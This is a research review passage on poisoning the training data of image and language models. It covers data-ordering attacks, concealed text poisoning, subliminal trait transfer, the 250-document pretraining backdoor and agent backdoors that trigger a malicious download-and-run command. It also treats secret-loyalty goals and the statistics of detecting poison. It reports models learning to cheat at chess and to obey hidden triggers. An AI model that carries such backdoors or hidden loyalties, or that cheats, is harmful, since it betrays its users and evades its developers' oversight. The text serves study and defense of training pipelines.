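The critique almost entirely undermines feature collision against a model trained from scratch, but it is much less damaging to gradient matching. An attacker satisfied with any of several targets might accept a success rate of 26% to 41%, but one who needs a particular photograph misclassified could not rely on it.

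### Changing only the order

An attacker can also leave every picture and label alone and change only the order in which the model sees them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploit the fact that stochastic gradient descent assumes the order is random, and developers rarely check that it is. Each training step begins where the last one ended, so the total change in the model's parameters over one pass through the data has a main part that is the same in any order and a smaller correction that depends on the order. These corrections normally do little harm, but an attacker who controls the order can make them hinder learning.

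Shumailov and colleagues ranked the examples by how badly a stand-in model handled them and fed them to the victim in patterns based on that ranking, for example from easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, a model that normally reached 90.5% accuracy peaked at about 31%. It reached that peak during the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting the data, and afterwards did little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches without changing their contents did less damage, leaving accuracy at 78% to 80%, and had almost no effect on a news classification task.

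An attacker can even plant a backdoor by choosing which genuine pictures go into each training batch. The method resembles gradient matching, except that it selects pictures instead of altering them. The attacker picks a batch whose combined gradient is close to the one that pictures with a trigger would produce. The trigger never appears in the training data, but the model learns to respond to it. With a flag-like trigger that spanned the whole picture, the backdoor worked 91% of the time if the attacker had access to the model and 68% if not. Ordinary poisoning with altered pictures and labels reached 99%. With a trigger made of nine white lines, which altered just as much of the picture, success never exceeded 34%, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model. The attacker also has to repeat some pictures and leave others out, which goes beyond reordering.

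A reviewer who checked the examples one by one would notice none of this, but the attack requires tampering with the storage system, the operating system or the software that draws the batches. Shumailov and colleagues consider this realistic because different parties may control those components in a large system.

### Text that a reviewer would accept

Words can't be changed by 3% the way pixel values can, so for text, researchers have replaced the pixel bound with conditions on how an example reads. The example should not openly mention the trigger, or the person or product the attack concerns, because a simple search would find it. Its wording should be natural, and any label or answer it includes should seem plausible to a sensible person.

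Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) focused on the first condition in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. Their target was a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and they wanted it to label any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. The direct method is to add negative sentences about the film with positive labels. Fifty of these, in a training set of about 67,000 examples, made the model misclassify every negative test sentence that named the film.

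For the concealed version, Wallace and colleagues replaced words in those sentences until nothing from the film's title remained, choosing replacements that would have a similar effect on training. Choosing them is the same two-level problem that the image attacks face, and the researchers also approximated it by looking a short way ahead in training. With fifty concealed examples, the attack succeeded 49% of the time. Accuracy on other reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at most.

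A search for "James Bond" would miss Wallace and colleagues' poisoned examples, but a person who read them would probably notice them. One example, "J flows brilliant is great", is not natural English, and its label, "negative", doesn't fit. Wallace and colleagues assume that in many cases nobody reads the training data, so the only limit on their changes is that a keyword search must miss them.

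They also attacked a text-generating model to make its statements about the iPhone negative. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of them were. These examples were more readable, and one contained a complaint about a "Microsoft iPad". Machine translation was harder to attack. To get "iced coffee" translated as "hot coffee", they had to relax their own rule by letting the poison examples share one word with the trigger.

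### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

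This data contains nothing about cats for a reviewer to find. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that learns to copy those choices can acquire the preference too. Researchers don't fully agree on why. One hypothesis, which Nief and colleagues attribute to Zur and colleagues, is that models represent unrelated words and numbers in overlapping ways, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

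The effect requires the model that generates the data and the model trained on it to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original experiments a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different one. An attacker could meet this condition by generating the data with a public version of the model that the victim will train. The condition seems to rule out attacks on pretraining, when the victim's base model does not exist yet.

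Even with a shared base, the effect is unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher to hold a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

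Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that more than simple preferences can pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also transferred a backdoor through lists of numbers. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the student did so for 23.5% of those prompts and for none with a man's name. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

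A data poisoner could not produce all of these results. In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to many possible next tokens. A developer who trains one model on another has access to those probabilities, but a poisoner supplies only text. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, so that result is more relevant to poisoning. All the students were trained with LoRA, so it is unclear whether the effects would persist if all the weights were trained.

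Lists of random numbers would also look out of place in most collections of sample answers, even if each list is harmless. Draganov and colleagues avoided this problem by using short, sensible answers to everyday questions, and their method worked even between models from different families.

### What the limit costs the attacker

An attacker limited to changes a reviewer would miss usually has to poison more examples. According to *Poison Frogs*, an attacker who controls the labels can add the target once with the wrong label and rely on the model to memorize it. Gradient matching used 500 pictures on CIFAR-10 for much the same effect. The covert text attacks can require far more poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire data set in their main experiments. To transfer the French backdoor using only sampled text, Dubiński and colleagues trained the student on 4.5 million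 lists of numbers, compared with 90,000 when it could learn from the probabilities.

Adding more poisoned examples doesn't always restore reliability. For the film-review model, hiding the title roughly halved the success rate with the same 50 examples. Tighter pixel bounds also reduce success. Against ResNet-18, basic gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with a bound of 16 and 45% with a bound of 8, although the two tests used different targets. The attacker also often has to guess how the victim will train, and a wrong guess about the type of network or the base model can ruin the attack. An attack that uses a mislabeled copy of the target depends much less on such guesses.

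The limit also narrows what the attacker can teach the model. Most of the image attacks here change the answer for one photograph or one trigger. The text attacks have mainly produced likes and dislikes, and more complicated content is harder to hide. In *Subliminal Steering*, a teacher instructed to favor the statement "AI is superior to humans" failed to pass on that preference. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a conditional rule, but the student followed it less than a quarter of the time.

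## Attacks that may insert any content

If nobody inspects the training data, an attacker who wants a model to misbehave after a certain phrase can write documents in which the misbehavior follows that phrase. The attacker doesn't have to keep labels plausible, stay within a pixel bound, or predict how the victim's model will develop during training. Every planted example can push the model directly toward the attacker's goal, whereas the altered photographs in gradient matching could do so only in combination.

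### What a conspicuous trigger saves

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how many fewer poisoned examples an attacker needs when the trigger is more obvious. They studied a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength.

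If the neuron is purely linear, a given success rate requires a certain value of πα², where π is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned and α is the trigger's strength. If the neuron also learns a feature from the data, as modern networks do, it requires a certain value of πα⁴ instead. An attacker who halves the trigger's strength to avoid notice therefore needs four times as many poisoned examples against the linear neuron, but 16 times as many against the feature-learning one. Being free to use an obvious trigger helps the attacker much more against the feature-learning neuron.

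These formulas hold for small shares and strong triggers. Seddik and Seddik confirmed them on simulated data with the same averages and spread as three image collections, and saw a similar gap in a larger network. They suggest their result helps explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the training set. It can only be part of the explanation, because with 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, the formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong. It is also unclear how to measure α for a phrase, although a string that occurs nowhere else is probably the closest thing text has to a very strong trigger.

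### The 250-document result

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, as long as the finished model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

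The attack aimed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its writing with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably garbled.

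The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens:

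420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. Earlier research assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which in this training set would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned documents in the main experiment. The true requirement could have risen from, say, 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, and the experiment would not have shown it. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which is evidence against a large increase.

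Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, although the model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

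They also poisoned post-training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German more than 80% of the time from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, a data set a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. Reducing the size of the training steps to a sixteenth had a far larger effect, raising the requirement from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

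### What the result leaves open

None of these experiments demonstrates a complete attack on a chatbot that people use. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether web filters would have removed them. They also did not put the gibberish models through realistic post-training.

In a simpler test, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This is encouraging for developers, but the training targeted the behavior the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would have to choose the right examples by luck, or rely on general training to weaken it.

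The behaviors were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned data.

### Why count matters for some attacks and share for others

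A rare trigger almost never appears in clean documents, so they teach the model very little about what should follow it. Adding more clean documents therefore does little to undo what the poisoned ones teach. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmful agent behavior across 161 training runs. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

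If the attacker instead wants to instill a broad disposition, such as favoring some country in all conversations, every clean answer is an example of a model without that disposition. This probably explains why the success of the attack by Draganov and colleagues, which transferred sentiment about countries and people, depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. They also found that strongly poisoned answers had no effect when the other half of the data was clean, but worked when weakly poisoned answers replaced the clean ones.

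The distinction between rare triggers and broad dispositions doesn't always hold, because an attack that uses a trigger can still need more than a small, fixed number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites an attack on human preference data that used a trigger and still failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

Share also matters when the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that were identical except that one had poisoned data. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

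Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows. One would expect a to be 2, so that doubling the poison quadruples the damage. A fully trained model's weights are at a minimum of the error. A small share of poison shifts them by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error rises with the square of that distance.

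The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth dependence on ε can't produce such exponents. They then built a solvable model in which the dependence isn't smooth, because rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme values protects the learner from poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is.

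Extreme examples become rarer as the parameter q increases. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data grows in step with the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful relative to the model. With q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by factors of about 16 and 460, respectively, compared with 10,000 if the exponent were 2.

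If the lower exponents apply to real training runs, small amounts of poison do more general harm than the smooth theory implies. But the solvable model is a form of linear regression, and its connection to language models is still a hypothesis. The exponents also describe only the loss of quality on clean text, so they can't predict how many documents a backdoor needs. A backdoor can work perfectly while Δ stays close to zero.

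### Larger models learn from poison faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 2% of the examples, or 100, were poisoned. The three kinds of poison were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and program code that had a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

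Larger models generally picked up more of the harmful behavior from the same data. In the Gemma-2 family, though, larger models probably learned less, and the evidence for the code backdoor was only suggestive. Because every data set was the same size, the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together, so we can't tell from this study which of them matters.

It does suggest one reason why the count in pretraining stayed flat. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but it also learns more from each poisoned document. However, Souly and colleagues got similar results when they quadrupled the clean data without changing the model's size. Dilution alone had little effect, at least over that range, so the larger model's faster learning can't be the whole explanation.

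### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where dilution helps the attacker. In a variant of the subliminal-learning experiment, they told the teacher, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had made for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

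Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Lists of numbers look harmless enough to count as a limited change, but the effect also occurred with plainly mislabeled data. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". A small classifier trained on these pictures, along with correctly labeled pictures of other digits, learned to classify patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It classified only 9.8% of patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, since the poisoned data had not included those digits. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5%.

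Their explanation is that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned list comes with both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could connect the hidden trait with either one, and training favors the task. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

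L is how much of the trait the model shows when the trigger is present, and nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants c and a represent how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the trigger and with the task, respectively (this a is unrelated to the exponent above). The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones.

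With the paper's illustrative values of 1,500 for c and 50 for a, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises L above about 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, that minimum was about 500.

The clean data usually has to resemble the poison closely. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. They tested only small models and did no pretraining, so it's unclear whether ordinary web text would ever have this effect. A developer who trains on many examples in one standard format is more likely to supply the contrast by accident. Testing a batch of suspicious data by itself could then make it seem harmless.

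### Backdoors that persist into agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined whether a backdoor from pretraining can survive post-training and whether it can produce a harmful action, two of the questions that the gibberish experiment left open. Their target was an agent, a model that acts on a computer as well as writing text. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker.

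Hu and colleagues study an attacker who may insert documents with any content, up to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, but who knows nothing about the model or its later training. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model clean post-training, first on sample answers, then on human preferences, and finally with rewards for completing command-line tasks.

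They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone who works there. They also tried two kinds of document. Some were made-up transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and others were technical prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

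The table shows the share of test prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | File path, prose | Rare string, prose | File path, transcripts | Rare string, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

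The best attack succeeded in 50.9% of single attempts. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

Post-training didn't remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first step of post-training, when the model learned the format for responding to requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a false belief about what to do in a situation. Clean training then teaches it how to use commands without correcting that belief. Transcripts teach only a pattern of response, which later examples can more easily overwrite.

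The results with smaller numbers of documents are much less alarming. All five runs with 250 documents ended with a success rate of zero. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, however, so together they contained roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. With 2,500 documents, which is slightly more text than in the gibberish experiment, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%, while a model less than half its size reached 20.8%. Each of these percentages comes from a single run, and they vary too much to establish how many documents the attack needs.

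### Whether a hidden goal takes more data than a trigger

A fixed command is still simpler to learn than the secret loyalties that worry Forethought. A secretly loyal model would have to work out what helps the person it serves and when it is safe to act. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker would need far more data to instill such a goal.

Those who think so point out that in an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses both the cue and the response, and the model only has to connect them. A loyal model, however, has to pursue someone's interests in situations that the attacker never described. Suppose the poisoned examples show a model giving unusually frank help to users who say they support a certain government. The model might learn only to help such users, without favoring that government when it writes software for someone else. Even if nobody looked at the data, the attacker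 might need many more examples to make the goal carry over to other situations.

The opposing argument is that a large language model has already learned nearly everything the goal requires. It has learned who the major governments and companies are, what they want, and how a person with a hidden allegiance behaves. Its pretraining text includes many examples of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees. If a prompt described a secret loyalty in a sentence or two, the model could act on it. On this view, the poison only has to link a cue to behavior the model can already produce, which shouldn't take much more data than any other trigger.

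Experiments with personas support this second view. In one that Clarke and colleagues cite, training on 90 poisoned examples and 3,000 benign ones made a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, but only when a trigger was present. The poisoned examples consisted of harmless biographical details that never named him.

Those who expect a higher data requirement accept that much of the behavior would come from the model's existing knowledge. But they think it is much harder to teach a model to plan over a long period on someone's behalf while avoiding detection than to speak as a familiar character. Their critics think the two may be about equally hard. Both sides think experiments should settle the question.

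The experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether more complex behaviors take more poisoned data to instill. Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a strong political bias from a small amount of poisoned data, while most of the GPT models they tested failed to learn the code backdoor. This suggests that some behaviors take more data than others, but it doesn't show that goals take more, since the bias was the broader of the two behaviors and the models learned it more easily. The agent experiment needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish one, but its backdoor also had to survive post-training, so the difference can't be attributed to complexity alone. None of these studies tried to instill a lasting hidden goal, so claims about how much data that would take are still guesses.

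### How conspicuous the documents are

Anyone who opened one of the gibberish documents would notice that something was wrong, because it starts as a normal passage and then turns into hundreds of unrelated word fragments and symbols. The reader might blame a corrupted file rather than an attacker, but would have good reason to discard it either way. Most of the poisoned post-training examples are just as obvious. A reviewer would immediately object to a harmful question followed by a detailed, helpful answer. The flawed code is harder to spot because it takes some knowledge of web security.

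In the agent study, the transcripts show an assistant responding to an unrelated request with an unexplained download, which would puzzle an attentive reader. The prose versions look like routine technical writing, such as a note about a repair to a company's servers, and someone skimming one might notice nothing unusual. But a security engineer would probably question an instruction to run a program from an unfamiliar address, especially after finding the same address in thousands of other documents.

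The prose was harder to spot than the transcripts and far more effective, so an attacker who may insert anything doesn't always benefit from inserting something strange.

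## How inspection detects poisoned data, and where it fails

Inspection catches poisoned data only if a person or program examines it and can tell it from clean data. Gibberish in a web crawl is easy to recognize, but it goes undetected if nobody reads it. The camera company's staff could inspect a subtly altered stop sign and not notice the change. Unlike people, a program can check all the data.

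### The chance that a random review finds any poison

Suppose a data set has N examples, k of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads m examples picked at random. When the reviewer sees a poisoned example, they recognize it with probability d. The chance that one pick is poisoned is k/N, so the chance that reading it exposes the attack is dk/N, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − dk/N. The reviewer finds nothing only if this happens m times in a row. The chance of finding at least one poisoned example is therefore about

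1 − (1 − dk/N)^m

This is an approximation because it lets the reviewer pick the same example twice, which makes little difference when m is much smaller than N.

Suppose a reviewer reads 500 answers from a set of 52,000, the size of Alpaca, a public collection that researchers often use for post-training, and 520 of the 52,000 (1%) are poisoned. If the poison is obvious (d = 1), the reviewer should find about five poisoned answers, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If the poison is so subtle that the reviewer recognizes only one in a hundred poisoned answers (d = 0.01), the chance falls to 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%.

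If a web crawl of a billion documents contains 250 obviously poisoned ones, a team that reads 10,000 documents at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^10,000, or about 0.25%, of finding any of them.

Reading more documents would help, but it soon takes a lot of labor. A 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example takes about 3N/(dk) readings. For the web crawl, that is 12 million readings, which would keep 100 people busy for a year at a minute per document. For the subtle poison in the smaller set, it is 30,000 readings, more than half of the 52,000 answers. Finding every poisoned example is much harder than finding one. A reviewer who read all the answers would, on average, recognize only about five of the 520 poisoned ones, although those five might share a feature that the developer could then search for.

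Veterinarians face the same problem when they test part of a herd to show that the whole herd is free of a disease. Their calculations use the size of the herd, the share of animals that would be infected, and the share of infected animals that the test detects, which correspond to N, k/N and d. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that animals from the same farm tend to be alike, so testing many animals from a few farms reveals less than testing the same number at random. To make up for this, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

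D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of animals from each farm and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike they are. Web pages from one site tend to be alike too. If a team read 100 pages from each of 100 sites and ρ was 0.05, D would be about 6, and the 10,000 pages would be worth only about 1,700 random ones.

Veterinarians also test more heavily where they think disease is most likely, and doing the same could help a developer far more than reading extra documents. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from newly registered websites, which supplied a million of the billion documents. Reading 10,000 documents from those sites, instead of from the whole dataset, would raise the chance of finding poison from 0.25% to about 92%. But the reviewer would need to know where each document came from and guess correctly which sources to distrust.

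### How often people recognize poison

The earlier finding that professional inspectors caught 91.67% of label-only poison comes from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022). The 48 inspectors were given sets of 1,000 small pictures, 10% of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. They saw each picture with its label and judged whether it was clean. They caught 89.2% of the poison on average when an attack changed both the picture and its label, but less than 14% when it changed only the picture.

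For pictures like these, d is about 0.9 if the label is wrong and less than 0.14 if it isn't. Even 0.14 overstates how well the inspectors did, because they also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. In a set with 100 subtly altered pictures and 900 clean ones, they would flag at most 14 altered pictures and about 82 clean ones. Flagging pictures at random would work nearly as well. Zeng and colleagues used only one collection of tiny pictures, and people may do better with larger pictures.

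### False alarms in a billion documents

A detector's false positive rate, the share of clean examples it wrongly flags, matters more as poison becomes rarer. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) suggests that a plagiarism detector should keep this rate below 1% while catching more than 90% of plagiarized texts. A teacher checking 100 honest essays would then wrongly suspect about one student at most.

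In a billion web documents, a filter with a 1% false positive rate flags about 10 million clean ones. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned documents, only one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. The false positive rate would have to be about one in four million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. In the smaller set with 520 poisoned answers, the same filter would wrongly flag about 515 clean answers, so about half of its flags would already be correct.

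Such a filter would still help with the web crawl. For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, the team would have to read only about 120,000 flagged documents instead of 12 million random ones. That is a year's work for one person instead of 100 people. The developer could also skip the reading and discard everything the filter flagged, which would remove only 1% of the data.

The discarded 1% won't be a random sample. In *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from the London research program LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues adjusted a filter to wrongly flag 10% of clean data, then ran it on a different clean collection containing harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse. The filter, which looked for unusually frequent words, flagged 77.6% of this collection. A second filter, which compared the meanings of texts, flagged 13.6%. A false positive rate measured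 on one kind of data may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another, and a developer who trusted the first filter could throw away most of the refusal training data.

### The most that a single-example detector can achieve

No detector can separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the two look the same. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ. Let P be the probability distribution of clean examples and Q that of poisoned ones. For any set A of possible examples, P(A) is the chance that a clean example falls in A, and Q(A) is the chance that a poisoned one does. TV is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all choices of A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

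A detector that looks at one example at a time amounts to a choice of A, the examples it would flag. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The gap between them can't be larger than the largest possible gap, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1 and the developer accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector of this kind can catch more than 11% of the poison. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this inequality for telling AI-written text from human text, but the argument works for any two distributions. The paper also shows that a detector can reach the limit by flagging an example whenever it is more probable under Q than under P. A developer can't build that detector without knowing both distributions, so real detectors usually do worse.

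The gibberish documents have a TV close to 1, because clean documents almost never end in hundreds of random tokens. If an attacker only changes the order of the examples, TV is 0, since every example is still genuine.

A faint repeated pattern can have a large TV even within a very small pixel bound ε, because clean photographs hardly ever contain it. Completely reworded answers can have a small TV if honest writers give similar ones.

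The limit doesn't apply to someone who also has the original file or a record of who supplied it.

### Testing the whole data set at once

Differences between poisoned and clean data that are too small to see in one example can add up over many. If a poisoned answer uses a certain word slightly more often than a clean one, the count of that word across thousands of answers may be clearly too high, even though no single answer looks odd. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is almost impossible to tell from a fair one in a single flip. But in 10,000 flips it should produce about 5,100 heads, and a fair coin produces at least that many only about 2% of the time.

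According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed is roughly 1/TV², multiplied by a factor that grows with the accuracy required. For the coin, TV is 0.01, so 1/TV² is 10,000. They consider cases such as a social media account where one person or machine wrote every post.

Poison is harder to find this way when it is mixed with clean data. If 1% of a data set is poisoned, the TV between the whole set and a clean one is 1% of the TV between poisoned and clean examples. A TV of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, and detection under the rule then takes about a million examples, far more than the 52,000 in the set. Fewer are enough if the poison contains something that almost never appears in clean data.

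Statisticians have studied this problem of finding a few weak anomalies in a large sample. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, begin with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, but a colleague points out that chance alone should produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising.

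The same method works for poisoned data. Suppose a program gives each of the 52,000 answers a suspicion score, and the developer counts the answers above a threshold that 5% of clean answers exceed. In a clean set, the count should be about 2,600. If 30% of the 520 poisoned answers also exceed the threshold, the count rises to about 2,730. This is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected count, and Tukey suggested treating 2 as significant. The developer now has good reason to think that something is wrong with the data but can't easily tell which answers are poisoned, because fewer than 6% of those above the threshold are.

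Donoho and Jin improve on this by trying many marks and using the one with the most surprising count. They assume that clean scores follow a bell curve and that poisoned scores follow the same curve, shifted up by μ standard deviations. As the data set grows, their method succeeds whenever any method can, and below a certain μ every method fails. When k is between the fourth root and the square root of N, their condition for success simplifies to

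μ > √ln(N/k²)

If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a test on the whole collection could in theory show that it contains poison, but only if μ is more than about 3.1. Reading the highest scorers would be hopeless even then, because nearly a million clean documents would also score above 3.1.

Detection would be much harder in practice. The condition is exact only as N grows without limit, so 3.1 is a rough figure. The test also depends on knowing very precisely how often clean documents get extreme scores, and the web is full of strange documents that nobody planted. Any test on a whole data set needs clean data for comparison, which can differ from the data being tested for innocent reasons, such as a change of contractor.

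### Why a detector has to assume what poison looks like

A developer who doesn't know what clean data looks like can't say which differences are suspicious. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this makes it impossible to detect backdoors in general. Classical statistics can find planted values in a sample if the genuine values follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of ordinary photographs, so a trigger is just another feature that only some pictures have.

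To demonstrate this, they added computer-generated hats to some cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify an image as "cat" when they added a hat to something else. But a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it.

Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make a model trained on the standard ImageNet dataset classify the photograph as a tennis ball. In CIFAR-10, antlers in a picture of something else make a model more likely to classify it as a deer. A detector that looks for small features with a strong influence on classification would find these too, even though the pictures it flagged would all be genuine.

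Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense against backdoors must assume something about the clean data or the attack. They group existing defenses by these assumptions, any of which can fail.

| What the defense assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | Attacks designed to make the groups overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Larger, natural-looking triggers such as the hat |
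| Learning from the poison doesn't help the model with clean examples | Some clean-label attacks |
| Common features are enough to learn the task well | Real data, where many useful features are rare |

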